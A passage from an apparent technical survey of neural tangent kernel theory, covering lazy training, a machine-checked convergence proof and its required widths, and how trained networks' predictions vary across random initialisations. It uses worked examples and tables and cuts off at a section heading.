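With $\alpha=100$ this two-weight network is as lazy as an extremely wide one. The final prediction is the same in every row, but in a larger model $\alpha$ can change it too.

Chizat and colleagues proved that when the initial output is zero, the weights move a distance of order $1/\alpha$ and the output stays within order $1/\alpha$ of the linearised model's output. For squared loss, they also proved that after $K$ steps of roughly the largest stable size, the gap between the two models' outputs is at most about $K^2\kappa_\alpha$ times the starting error. Because of the factor $K^2$, this bound is useful only for short runs or very small $\kappa_\alpha$. For models with enough weights to fit any targets near the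 start, they proved a bound that does not depend on training time.

Width enters through the scale that usually comes with it. Suppose the output is a sum over $m$ random units, multiplied by a factor $c(m)$. Chizat and colleagues showed that $\kappa$ is then on average at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{m\,c(m)}.$$

All the proofs above use $c(m)=1/\sqrt m$, which makes both terms shrink as the network widens, so training becomes lazy. With $c(m)=1/m$, the second term stays at 1 at every width, and the units can still move substantially. Larger starting weights also raise the scale. In a ReLU network with $D$ weight layers and no bias terms, doubling every starting weight multiplies the output by $2^D$.

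Chizat, Oyallon and Bach measured laziness in a standard image classifier, VGG-11, by counting the ReLU units that were active on the same inputs before and after training. As they raised the output scale $\alpha$ from 1 to $10^7$, the network approached its linearisation and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell. They don't dispute that networks with the usual initialisation become lazy as all their layers grow without limit, but they claim that the networks that work well in practice are far from that limit. This is compatible with the measurements of Lee and colleagues, who used small learning rates and mostly small training sets, which both help the linearisation hold.

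### A machine-checked proof and the width it needs

For eight years, mathematicians had checked these arguments only by reading them. In November 2026, Zhu published a version in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* that the proof assistant Lean has checked in full. Lean accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the definitions.

The theorem is about a network with one hidden layer and a smooth, bounded activation function such as tanh, trained by gradient flow on squared loss. The output carries the factor $1/\sqrt m$, and training changes both the input and the output weights but not the constants inside the units. The units start in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is zero. If the width is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the training path exists, is unique, and satisfies

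$$|f_t(X)-Y|^2\le|Y|^2e^{-\lambda_0t/2}.$$

The proof assumes only that the inputs have bounded length and that the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel is at least $\lambda_0>0$. Earlier work proves the eigenvalue bound for normally distributed weights and non-parallel inputs, but Lean has not checked that result.

Formalising the argument exposed gaps. Zhu's submitted version assumed the bound on each unit's movement, and the final version proves it. Zhu also found that the proof depends on how one measures movement. If one measures it by the largest change in any unit, the network's curvature can grow as $\sqrt m$, and the usual proof that the linearisation is accurate fails. With Euclidean distance, the curvature falls as $1/\sqrt m$ and the proof works.

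Lean also makes the constants explicit, so the width can be calculated. Zhu did this for tanh units, random inputs and a 1% chance of failure. The table compares the results with widths at which Lee and colleagues saw a network and its linearisation behave alike.

| Evidence | Network | Training examples | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, width for the kernel to start near its limit | One hidden layer, 8 inputs | 16 | $1.8$–$2.7\times10^{8}$ |
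| Zhu, width for the kernel to stay there | One hidden layer, 8 inputs | 16 | $2.5$–$5.4\times10^{15}$ |
| Zhu, width for the kernel to stay there | One hidden layer, 16 inputs | 32 | $1.0$–$5.5\times10^{16}$ |
| Lee and colleagues, experiment | Three convolutional layers | 128 | 512 channels |
| Lee and colleagues, experiment | Five hidden layers | 256 | 2,048 units |
| Lee and colleagues, experiment | Residual network | 50,000 | 1,024 channels |

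The smallest network covered by the theorem for 16 examples would have more than $2\times10^{16}$ trainable weights, which would take about 90 petabytes to store at four bytes each. The experiments use more data and networks about a trillion times narrower.

The theorem gives a width that is sufficient for any data with the stated $\lambda_0$, while each experiment shows close agreement in only one setting. Even so, most of the gap probably comes from the proofs. Du and colleagues calculate the width for a worst case that real data rarely match, in which the whole error shrinks at the slowest possible rate, all the examples pull each unit in the same direction, and the changes in all $n^2$ entries of the kernel reinforce one another.

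Zhu found that a better variance estimate reduces the width needed to bring the starting kernel close to its limit by an estimated factor of 36 to 53 for 16 examples, and 94 to 121 for 32. But the better estimate does not reduce the far larger width in the table, which is needed to keep the kernel constant during training. Zhu says the theorem has little practical reach and is mainly valuable as a check of the theory. The theorem also excludes ReLU units, deeper networks and the cross-entropy loss.

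### Outputs that keep growing

These proofs don't cover cross-entropy with ordinary labels, because the outputs never stop growing, although they grow slowly. For one example with target class 1, one output $f$ and a predicted probability $s(f)$, the output rises at the rate $1-s(f)$ if the kernel is constant and equal to 1. Starting from 0, it reaches 6.9 at time 1,000 and 13.8 at time 1,000,000.

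A wide network can therefore train for a long time before it leaves the region where its linearisation is accurate. Lee and colleagues saw this in networks trained to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images. Narrow networks drifted from their linearisations early, and their outputs ended far from those of the linearisations. Wider networks began to drift later. A network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained with cross-entropy on the full MNIST training set, behaved much like its linearisation.

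As the previous section noted, Plenk and colleagues restored the constant kernel either by giving every class a positive target probability or by adding a penalty that pulls the weights back towards $\theta_0$. They proved that, with either change, the gap between the network and its linearisation is at most of order $(\log m)^c/\sqrt m$ at all times, where the constant $c$ depends on the architecture. This is nearly the rate for squared loss.

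Softened targets work because they put the minimum of the loss at a finite output. In the example above, $f$ stops at 2.2 with a target probability of 0.9 and at 4.6 with 0.99. With less softening, the output has to move further and the loss is flatter where it stops, so the theorem requires a wider network.

Plenk and colleagues tested this on a four-layer network that learned to tell odd digits from even. With ordinary labels, the kernel kept growing. With softened labels, it settled at a value noticeably different from its initial one. With a penalty of strength $\beta=0.01$, it hardly changed, even at a fairly modest width.

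The penalty also preserves more of the starting point than squared loss does, because it stops the network from fitting the training data completely. For the same single example with an ordinary label, a kernel of 1 and $\beta=0.01$, the trained output solves $f=f_0+100\,(1-s(f))$. Training ends at 3.36 if the untrained network outputs 0, and at 3.62 if it outputs 1. About a quarter of the difference between the two seeds remains on the training example itself, where the predicted probabilities are 0.966 and 0.974.

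## How predictions vary from seed to seed in infinitely wide networks, 2019 onwards

At infinite width the tangent kernel is the same for every seed, so a trained network's prediction depends on the seed only through the initial function $f_0$. The spread of trained predictions therefore follows from the spread of predictions before training, which researchers had largely worked out in the 1990s.

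### Random networks have Gaussian outputs

Neal (1994) showed that a network with random Gaussian output weights approaches a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. Neal was studying Bayesian inference, which needs a probability distribution over functions before any data arrive. He concluded that with such a distribution, the network doesn't have to be kept small to avoid overfitting.

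In the ReLU network with one hidden layer from the section on the tangent kernel, every weight starts as an independent standard normal number. Each hidden unit adds an independent random amount with mean zero to the output, and by the central limit theorem the sum of many such amounts is close to normal. The outputs at several inputs are also close to jointly normal, because each unit contributes one random vector with an entry per input.

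A joint normal distribution with mean zero has only its covariances left to specify. They form the initial-output kernel

$$K(x,x')=\mathbb E\big[f_0(x)\,f_0(x')\big],$$

where the average runs over random starting weights. Many papers call it the NNGP kernel, for "neural network Gaussian process". Neal's argument did not give a formula for it, but Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, calculated it for certain activation functions. For the ReLU network and inputs of length 1 at an angle $\varphi$,

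$$K(x,x')=\frac1\pi\Big[\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi\Big].$$

$K$ is the part of the tangent kernel $\Theta$ that comes from the output weights. Training the input weights adds $(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi/\pi$. At every input of length 1, an untrained network's output has variance $K(x,x)=1$, while $\Theta(x,x)=2$.

### Mean and variance after training

Write $Q=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$ for the row of $n$ weights that kernel regression puts on the training targets. The closed-form solution from 2018 then reads

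$$f(x)=QY+f_0(x)-Qf_0(X).$$

Lee and colleagues turned this into a distribution over seeds:

1. Neither $Q$ nor $Y$ depends on the seed, and $f_0$ has mean zero everywhere. The mean prediction is therefore $QY$.
2. The rest, $f_0(x)-Qf_0(X)$, is a weighted sum of jointly normal numbers, so the prediction is itself normally distributed.
3. Its variance is the variance of $f_0(x)$, plus that of $Qf_0(X)$, minus twice their covariance:

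$$\sigma^2(x)=K(x,x)+Q\,K(X,X)\,Q^\top-2\,Q\,K(X,x).$$

This is the seed variance at $x$. At a training input $x_i$, the row $Q$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so the three terms cancel and every seed gives the same output. The formula does not contain the targets $Y$, so replacing all the labels with random ones would change the mean prediction but not the spread around it.

Stopping training at time $t$ replaces $Q$ with $Q_t=Q\,(I-e^{-\Theta(X,X)t})$ in both the mean and the variance. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi's *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (2019) uses these formulas to compute the test loss of an infinite collection of networks without training any. The average squared error over seeds is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance between seeds, $\sigma^2$.

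### A worked example

Suppose we train the ReLU network on one example, $x_1$, with target 1, and test it on an input $x$ at 60° to $x_1$. Both inputs have length 1.

1. The initial-output kernel is $K(x,x_1)=\frac1\pi\big[0.8660+\frac{2\pi}{3}\times0.5\big]=0.6090$.
2. The tangent kernel is $\Theta(x,x_1)=0.6090+\frac23\times0.5=0.9423$, and $\Theta(x_1,x_1)=2$.
3. Hence $Q=0.9423/2=0.4712$. Since the target is 1, this is also the mean prediction.
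4. The variance is $1+0.4712^2-2\times0.4712\times0.6090=0.648$.

The same steps give the other rows of the table. The last column is the share of seeds that give a negative prediction, which would be the wrong class if the sign of the output decided between two classes.

| Angle from $x_1$ | $K(x,x_1)$ | Mean prediction | Seed variance | Negative predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0% |
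| 30° | 0.881 | 0.801 | 0.230 | 5% |
| 60° | 0.609 | 0.471 | 0.648 | 28% |
| 90° | 0.318 | 0.159 | 0.924 | 43% |
| 120° | 0.109 | −0.029 | 1.007 | 51% |
| 180° | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 50% |

Before training, the variance is 1 everywhere. Training removes all of it at the training input, about a third at 60°, and none at 180°. At 120° training adds a little variance, because $\Theta(x,x_1)$ is slightly negative there while $K(x,x_1)$ is positive, so the correction goes the wrong way on average. At 60° the standard deviation is 0.81, and two independently trained networks would predict opposite signs 40% of the time. The predictions of 0.04 and 1.05 from the two seeds in the earlier example are typical for this angle.

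Widening a network only brings its variance closer to the values in the table, which already describe the infinite-width limit. More data can reduce the variance, depending on where the new examples lie. Adding a second training example on the other side of the test input, also at 60° from it and 120° from $x_1$, lowers the variance from 0.648 to 0.340. If the second example is directly opposite the test input instead, the variance is 0.650, slightly higher than with one example.

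Hemachandra, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Neural Active Learning with Initialization-Robustness Guarantees*, used the variance in predictions across seeds to choose which inputs to label from an unlabelled pool, aiming for networks that agree across random starts. Because the variance doesn't depend on the labels, they could choose the inputs before labelling any of them or training any network.

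To save computation, they replaced $\sigma^2$ with a simpler expression that contains only $\Theta$. It overestimates the seed variance, but selection depends only on how the candidates rank. In their experiments, the simpler expression correlated strongly with the measured spread across random initialisations. Networks trained on the chosen inputs were also more accurate than networks trained on inputs chosen by other methods, most clearly when labelled data were scarce.

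### The check with 100 networks

Lee and colleagues tested the formulas on 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, each with its own random initialisation. They trained all of them on the same 128 examples with full-batch gradient descent and squared loss. They recorded the networks' outputs for inputs along the straight line between two training inputs from different classes. Throughout training, the mean and variance of the 100 outputs stayed close to the calculated curves.

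This is good evidence that the formulas describe real networks when the layers are wide and the dataset is small, here with 64 units per layer for every training example. It is less precise than the plots may suggest, because the variance measured from 100 networks has a standard error of about 14%. A discrepancy of 10% would therefore be hard to see.

### Classification

The Gaussian formulas are for squared loss. Plenk and colleagues extended the calculation to cross-entropy, assuming either softened labels or a penalty on moving away from $\theta_0$, both of which keep the kernel constant. With cross-entropy, the trained output is not a weighted sum of initial outputs, so its distribution over seeds isn't normal and has no simple formula.

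Sampling the predictions of trained networks still takes little computation. One draws the initial outputs at the training and test inputs from the normal distribution with covariance $K$, solves an equation for the trained outputs at the training inputs, and computes the test outputs from those. Each draw stands in for a complete training run. On a one-dimensional problem with three classes, the sampled predictions closely matched those of wide networks that Plenk and colleagues had trained from different random initialisations.

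With the penalty, some seed variance remains even on the training examples, as the single-example case in the previous section showed. This variance depends on the labels, unlike the variance under squared loss.

### Why the spread is not a Bayesian posterior

It is tempting to read the spread over seeds as a measure of what the data leave uncertain. Bayesian inference has a precise version of that idea. It starts from a distribution over functions, called the prior, and conditions it on the observed data to get the posterior. If the prior is the distribution of infinitely wide random networks, the posterior prediction at $x$ is normal with

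$$\text{mean }K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}Y,\qquad \text{variance }K(x,x)-K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x).$$

Guess and check would sample from this distribution if it could run at infinite width, because it keeps random networks that already fit the data and does not change them. Gradient descent instead changes each random network until it fits the data, and $\Theta$ rather than $K$ determines how the network's predictions change.

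The difference in the mean is easy to see in the one-example case. The last column is for a modified training method, described next.

| Angle from $x_1$ | Ordinary training: mean, variance | Bayesian posterior: mean, variance | Modified training: mean, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.471, 0.648 | 0.609, 0.629 | 0.471, 1.556 |
| 90° | 0.159, 0.924 | 0.318, 0.899 | 0.159, 1.949 |
| 180° | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

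The variance after ordinary training is never below that of the Bayesian posterior. The leftover $f_0(x)-Qf_0(X)$ is the error made by estimating $f_0(x)$ from the values of $f_0$ at the training inputs. For a random function with covariance $K$, the posterior's weights, $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}$, minimise the mean squared error, so $Q$ can do no better. At 60° the two variances differ by $(0.471-0.609)^2=0.019$.

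Changing the prior does not make ordinary training Bayesian. To get the mean right for every training set, the prior's covariance would have to be a constant multiple of $\Theta$, say $c\,\Theta$. The posterior variance in the example would then be $c\,(2-\Theta(x,x_1)^2/2)$. Matching the seed variance of 1 at 180° requires $c=0.5$, but this gives a posterior variance of 0.778 at 60°, where the seed variance is 0.648.

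Lee and colleagues note that if only the last layer is trained, the tangent kernel equals $K$ and each trained network is an exact sample from the posterior. The hidden layers, however, learn nothing. Ordinary training also gives samples from a posterior in the special case where $K$ and $\Theta$ are proportional, as they are for networks with no activation function and no bias terms.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a way to train every layer and still end with a posterior. Their diagnosis is that the starting outputs vary too little. The kernel $\Theta$ includes a part from the hidden layers' weights, $\Theta-K$, but the initial function has only the covariance $K$. So they add the missing randomness by hand:

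1. Draw a second, independent set of random weights, and set those of its last layer to zero. Call the result $\theta^*$.
2. Define the function $\delta(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\theta^*$. At infinite width it is independent of $f_0$ and has covariance $\Theta-K$.
3. Train $f(x;\theta)+\delta(x)$ in place of $f(x;\theta)$, and never update $\delta$.

The starting function now has covariance $K+(\Theta-K)=\Theta$, and $\Theta$ is still the kernel that governs training. The trained prediction is therefore a sample from the posterior for a prior with covariance $\Theta$, with mean $QY$ and variance $\Theta(x,x)-Q\,\Theta(X,x)$. In the example, the starting variance doubles from 1 to 2, and training reduces it to 1.556 at 60°.

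He and colleagues proved that, in the infinite-width limit, an ensemble of these modified networks is always at least as cautious as an ordinary one. Whether caution helps depends on the data. They trained both kinds of ensemble to predict delays on 700,000 flights from 2008, then tested them on later flights. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones when the test flights were close in time to the training flights, but their performance fell less as the gap grew.

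On handwritten digits, an ensemble of ten modified networks made about 0.2% more errors than an ensemble of ten ordinary ones. But when He and colleagues mixed in images of letters, the modified ensemble had over 15% lower error among predictions made with at least 60% confidence. A larger test, with CIFAR-10 photographs and images of house numbers, showed no clear difference between the two. An ensemble that is a proper Bayesian posterior isn't automatically better, since the prior may be wrong for the task.

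### Starting from zero output

Making the untrained network output zero everywhere should remove the seed variance, because every term of $\sigma^2$ contains $K$, and $K$ is then zero. Setting all the weights to zero would achieve this, but such a network can't train, as an earlier section explained. Zero-output initialisation instead keeps the weights random and makes their contributions to the output cancel.

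The usual construction, which Chen, Li and Lin (2024) describe in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, uses two copies of a network with identical random starting weights:

$$f(x)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(f^{(1)}(x)-f^{(2)}(x)\big).$$

The two copies cancel exactly at the start, but their gradients have opposite signs, so the first step pushes them apart and the network starts to learn. Because of the factor $1/\sqrt2$, each copy contributes half of $\Theta$, so the tangent kernel and the matrix $Q$ are unchanged. The leftover from $f_0$ is gone, so at infinite width every seed ends at the same function, $QY$. In the example, every run predicts 0.471 at 60°.

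A network whose output starts at zero trains to the canonical solution, which setting all the weights to zero gives only for linear models. This solution is also the average of infinitely many ordinary networks. Averaging ten ordinary networks would cut the variance at 60° from 0.648 to 0.065, while a single zero-output network, built from two copies, cuts it to zero. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025) mention a shortcut in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, training $f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)$, which subtracts a frozen copy of the untrained network.

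Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, generalise the idea with what they call a shifted network, which starts from any function $m(x)$ the user chooses. If training also includes the penalty $\tfrac\beta2|\theta-\theta_0|^2$, a single run ends near

$$m(x)+\Theta(x,X)\big(\Theta(X,X)+\beta I\big)^{-1}\big(Y-m(X)\big).$$

This is the mean of a Bayesian posterior with prior mean $m$, prior covariance $\Theta$ and noise of variance $\beta$ in the targets. Earlier papers used the same penalty but assumed that wide networks stay close to their linearisation under it. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues proved that they do.

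A less drastic option is to multiply an ordinary network's output by 0.1, which leaves $Q$ unchanged and divides the seed variance by 100. In a finite network, however, a smaller output scale can also take training out of the linearised regime, according to Chizat and colleagues' criterion.

Agreement between runs is not evidence that they are right. When networks start with zero output, every seed predicts exactly 0 at 180° from the training example, because the example has no influence on the prediction there. Ordinary networks give different predictions at that point depending on the seed, which can at least alert us that the predictions are unreliable.

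### How random outputs slow learning

Chen and colleagues asked what the leftover from $f_0$ costs as the dataset grows. Their main theorem is about fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, trained by gradient flow on noisy labels, with inputs spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional sphere. Training may stop at any time that grows with $n$. For a wide enough network with an ordinary random start, the average squared error on new inputs is then at least of order

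$$n^{-3/(d+3)},$$

even if the function to be learned is very smooth. A well-chosen stopping time comes arbitrarily close to this rate, so the bound is essentially tight. The argument has three parts:

1. Subtract $f_0$ from everything. Learning the target function $f^*$ from the start $f_0$ produces the same errors as learning $f^*-f_0$ from a zero start.
2. The initial function is rough. Chen and colleagues measure roughness by a number $s$, defined relative to $\Theta$, where larger means smoother. They prove that a random $f_0$ has every smoothness below $3/(d+1)$ and none from that value upwards.
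3. Consequently $f^*-f_0$ is rough however smooth $f^*$ is. With a zero start, a target of smoothness $s$ can be learned to an error of order $n^{-s(d+1)/(s(d+1)+d)}$, and putting in $s=3/(d+1)$ gives the rate in the theorem.

When a network has an ordinary initialisation, training must remove its initial function, but can do so only near the training inputs. In high dimensions, most new inputs are far from all the training inputs. The table shows how many times more data is needed to halve the error, treating these rates as exact. The zero-output column assumes a target with $s=1$.

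| Input dimension $d$ | Rate, ordinary start | Data to halve the error, ordinary start | Data to halve the error, zero-output start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $n^{-0.375}$ | 6.3 times | 3.6 times |
| 10 | $n^{-0.231}$ | 20 times | 3.8 times |
| 784 | $n^{-0.0038}$ | about $10^{79}$ times | 4.0 times |

The last row uses the number of pixels in an MNIST digit. The theorem implies that, in this case, no dataset of practical size would reduce the error from $f_0$ much.

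Chen and colleagues tested the effect on artificial data with $d=5$ and $d=10$, using networks 20 times as wide as the number of examples and averaging over 20 trials. With a smooth target, the error fell faster with $n$ from the zero-output start than from the ordinary one. The range of $n$ was narrow because more data required a wider network. They also estimated the smoothness of the labelling functions behind MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), and found values far above $3/(d+1)$, which is about 0.004 for MNIST. If the theory held for these tasks, the random start, rather than the difficulty of the images, would limit how fast the error fell.

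This could be a reason to use zero-output starts. It could also be a sign that the theory misses something about real networks, because networks with ordinary random starts learn high-dimensional image tasks well. Chen and colleagues draw both conclusions in the preprint but only the second in the published abstract.

The two are compatible, and the theorem is a good reason to start from zero output if the network is in the linearised regime. But the last row of the table can't be right for networks in practice, so at least one assumption must fail. It may be the constant kernel, or the even spread of inputs over all $d$ dimensions. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so a new digit usually has training examples close by, and training on these removes more of $f_0$ than the theorem allows.

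### Estimating the spread without an ensemble

The seed variance is useful as a warning that an input is unfamiliar, but the formula requires inverting an $n\times n$ matrix, and the alternative is to train many networks. Zanger and colleagues proposed to get it from a single extra model. Their starting point is the variance of the modified networks of He and colleagues,

$$\Theta(x,x)-\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\Theta(X,x).$$

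The second term has the form $QY$, with the kernel values $\Theta(X,x)$ in place of the targets $Y$, so a network that starts near zero output and trains on those values will compute it without inverting a matrix. In the example with a test input at 60°, this extra network would learn the target 0.942 at $x_1$ and predict $0.471\times0.942=0.444$ at the test input. The variance is $2-0.444=1.556$, as in the table above.

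Because doing this separately for every test input would be slow, the method gives the network a second input, the context, which specifies the point whose kernel values it should predict, and trains it on many contexts at once. At test time, the network receives the test point as both its ordinary input and its context. This is an approximation, because the network has to generalise to contexts it was not trained on. Zanger and colleagues also compute the kernel from the last layer's gradients only.

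They tested it on four sets of small images by training on one set and measuring how well the estimated variance separated its images from images in the other sets. The score below is the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of 3 networks | 92.3% |
| Ensemble of 15 networks | 94.0% |
| Random network distillation | 94.4% |
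| Single-model variance estimate | 96.6% |
| The same, with augmented images as contexts | 98.2% |

The score depends only on how the method ranks the images, and the method estimates the variance of the modified networks. A better score here therefore doesn't mean a more accurate estimate of seed variance. In the example, the figure is 1.556 for the modified networks and 0.648 for ordinary training.

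Random network distillation, the third method in the table, turns out to be closer to ordinary seed variance. It trains one network, the predictor, to imitate a second random network that stays fixed, and uses the remaining error at a new input as the warning signal. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, worked out what that error measures at infinite width. If $u_0$ is the predictor's initial function and $g$ the fixed network, the error after training is

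$$\big[u_0(x)-g(x)\big]-Q\big[u_0(X)-g(X)\big].$$

This is the leftover from before, with $u_0-g$ in place of $f_0$. Since $u_0$ and $g$ are independent and each has covariance $K$, their difference has covariance $2K$, so the average squared error is exactly twice the seed variance of ordinary networks. In the example it would be 1.296 at 60°.

A single squared error is a very noisy estimate of its average, but a network with many outputs has many errors to average. At infinite width these errors are independent, even though the outputs share hidden layers. Half the mean squared error over $H$ outputs has the same distribution as the variance measured from $H+1$ separately trained networks. With 200 outputs, the standard error is about 10% of the true variance.

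## The extra seed noise of finite width, 2019 onwards

In the variance formulas for infinite width, the tangent kernel is the same for every seed. At finite width, the kernel depends on the starting weights, so two networks with the same initial function can still learn different functions from the same data.

Zero-output initialisation shows this clearly because every seed starts from the same function, zero. At infinite width, the earlier ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on one example $x_1$ with target 1, predicts 0.471 for every seed on a test input $x$ at 60° to $x_1$. With 100 units in each of the two copies, the ratio $\Theta(x,x_1)/\Theta(x_1,x_1)$ differs between seeds, so the linearised network's prediction varies with a standard deviation of about 0.066. One seed might give 0.41 and another 0.54. With 10,000 units in each copy, the standard deviation is 0.0066.

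### Splitting the seed variance

Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out how this kernel noise combines with the noise from the initial function. Write $\hat Q$ for the row $\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$ that one seed's own starting kernel gives, and keep $Q$ for the row that comes from the kernel averaged over seeds. The fully trained linearised network then computes

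$$f(x)=\underbrace{f_0(x)+Q\,(Y-f_0(X))}_{\text{initial function}}+\underbrace{(\hat Q-Q)\,Y}_{\text{kernel}}-\underbrace{(\hat Q-Q)\,f_0(X)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

Each part contributes a variance over seeds:

- The **initial-function term** is the infinite-width seed variance from the previous section, and it survives however wide the network is.
- The **kernel term** is the variance that would remain if every network started from zero output. It falls as $1/m$.
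- The **interaction term** needs both kinds of noise at once, because a random kernel is correcting a random initial function. It also falls as $1/m$.

There is also a covariance between the parts, of order $1/m$, and a remainder of order $1/m^2$. The kernel and interaction terms follow from the approximation

$$\hat Q-Q\;\approx\;\big[\Theta(x,X)-Q\,\Theta(X,X)\big]\,\bar\Theta(X,X)^{-1},$$

where $\bar\Theta$ is the average kernel and $\Theta$ the seed's own. With one training example at 60°, the bracket is an average over $m$ independent units, and the kernel term comes to $0.438\,y_1^2/m$. The interaction term replaces $y_1^2$ with the variance of $f_0(x_1)$, which is 1.

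| Width | Initial-function term | Kernel term, target 1 | Kernel term, target 10 | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.648 | 0.0044 | 0.44 | 0.0044 |
| 10,000 | 0.648 | 0.000044 | 0.0044 | 0.000044 |

The kernel term depends on the targets, but the initial-function term does not. Making the targets ten times larger multiplies the kernel term by 100, which at width 100 raises it from negligible to two thirds of the initial-function term.

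The variance at finite width is infinite because very rare seeds give a nearly singular kernel matrix $\Theta(X,X)$, which leads to enormous predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues instead use the variance of the distribution that the predictions approach as the network widens. They prove that the variance measured from any fixed number of seeds approaches what the same number of draws from that distribution would give.

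In a toy problem with two inputs, they trained 300 linearised networks of width 512. The initial function alone produced a variance of up to about 0.11, the kernel alone up to about 0.027, and the interaction less than 0.0003. The variance from the initial function grew with distance from the training points, while the variance from the kernel depended on the angle to them. On 100 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, the kernel and interaction terms fell as $1/m$ and the remainder as $1/m^2$, including in networks deeper than the proof covers.

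### Removing one source at a time

Two simple changes to an ensemble isolate the main sources, and both work with ordinary nonlinear training:

1. To leave only kernel noise, subtract each network's initial output and train $f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)$.
2. To leave only initial-function noise, draw one set of starting weights $\theta_0^c$ and give it to every member of the ensemble. Each member trains $f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0^c)+g(x)$, where $g$ is a second random network that differs between members and never trains. All members then have the same starting kernel but different initial functions.

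Isolating the interaction term requires inverting the kernel matrix, which is too expensive for large datasets.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured test accuracy and how well the variance within each ensemble distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The score for the second measure is again the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so 50% is chance. The unfamiliar images in the table are letters for the MNIST networks and photographs of scenes for the CIFAR-10 networks.

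| Networks, full training set | Seed noise present | Test accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, width 1,024, 5 networks | Both | 95.70% | 93.0% |
| | Kernel only | 94.43% | 87.3% |
| | Initial function only | 97.48% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 256 channels, 5 networks | Both | 62.68% | 88.4% |
| | Kernel only | 57.03% | 79.1% |
| | Initial function only | 58.83% | 86.4% |
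| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, cross-entropy, 8 networks | Both | 89.36% | 89.1% |
| | Kernel only | 89.56% | 89.5% |
| | Initial function only | 89.01% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, squared loss, 8 networks | Both | 77.94% | 82.3% |
| | Kernel only | 77.88% | 82.9% |
| | Initial function only | 75.34% | 78.4% |

Whether each source of noise helps depends on the network and the data. Removing the kernel noise helped on MNIST but hurt the small convolutional networks. The ranking of the ensembles also depended on which unfamiliar images they had to detect. When the convolutional networks had only 1,000 training images, the kernel-only ensemble was the best of the three at detecting house numbers (56.2% against 51.6% with both sources) and the worst at detecting scenes (69.1% against 78.9%).

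The WideResNet, a much larger standard image classifier, is the most realistic test, and its results are less impressive than the accompanying summary suggests. With cross-entropy, removing the initial function gains less than half a percentage point, which is about as large as the variation between repeated experiments. Kobayashi and colleagues mark a gain as notable at $p<0.2$, a threshold that chance alone would pass one time in five. With squared loss, the drop for the shared-start ensemble is several times larger than the variation between repeated experiments. The squared-loss result is decent evidence that noise present at the start can still affect a practical network after its training loss has reached almost zero.

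The theory covers much less than these experiments. The proofs are for networks with one hidden layer and squared loss, and the extension to deeper networks is an informal argument. The proofs also assume that the noise in the kernel is uncorrelated with the initial function, which holds only for some constructions. The result for nonlinear training assumes that training changes the kernel by only order $1/m$, whereas Lee and colleagues proved a bound of order $1/\sqrt m$ and measured a change close to $1/m$.

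That result also leaves open whether the kernel noise survives training. It shows that nonlinear training shifts the seed variance by an amount of order $1/m$, the same order as the kernel and interaction terms, so the shift could in principle cancel them. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measured the ratio of the shift to the two terms. On subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ratio stayed bounded as the networks widened, so the evidence that the noise survives is partly experimental.

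### Why the noise explodes when a network can only just fit

Seed variance is part of the average squared error on new inputs, so kernel noise adds directly to test error. This extra error is small in wide networks but very large near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network is just large enough to fit every training example.

The mechanism appears in a simple model where the seed assigns each input $p$ independent standard normal features, and gradient descent fits $n$ targets with a linear model that starts from zero weights. The initial function is zero, so all the seed noise comes from the features. By a standard result on random matrices, the variance of the prediction at a new input is $|Y|^2/(p-n-1)$ when $p>n+1$. The table uses 100 examples with targets of $+1$ or $-1$.

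| Number of weights | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance over seeds | 100 | 11.1 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.010 |

When there are barely more weights than training examples, the features of some combination of examples almost cancel. Matching the targets for that combination takes very large weights, which produce large, seed-dependent outputs on other inputs. Such near-cancellations are rare when there are many more weights than examples.

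Test error therefore often falls as a model grows, rises to a peak near the threshold, then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the peak is rigorously understood in linear, random-feature and kernel models, where it comes from this kind of near-singular matrix. There is still no complete theory for nonlinear deep networks.

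### Averaging over seeds removes the peak

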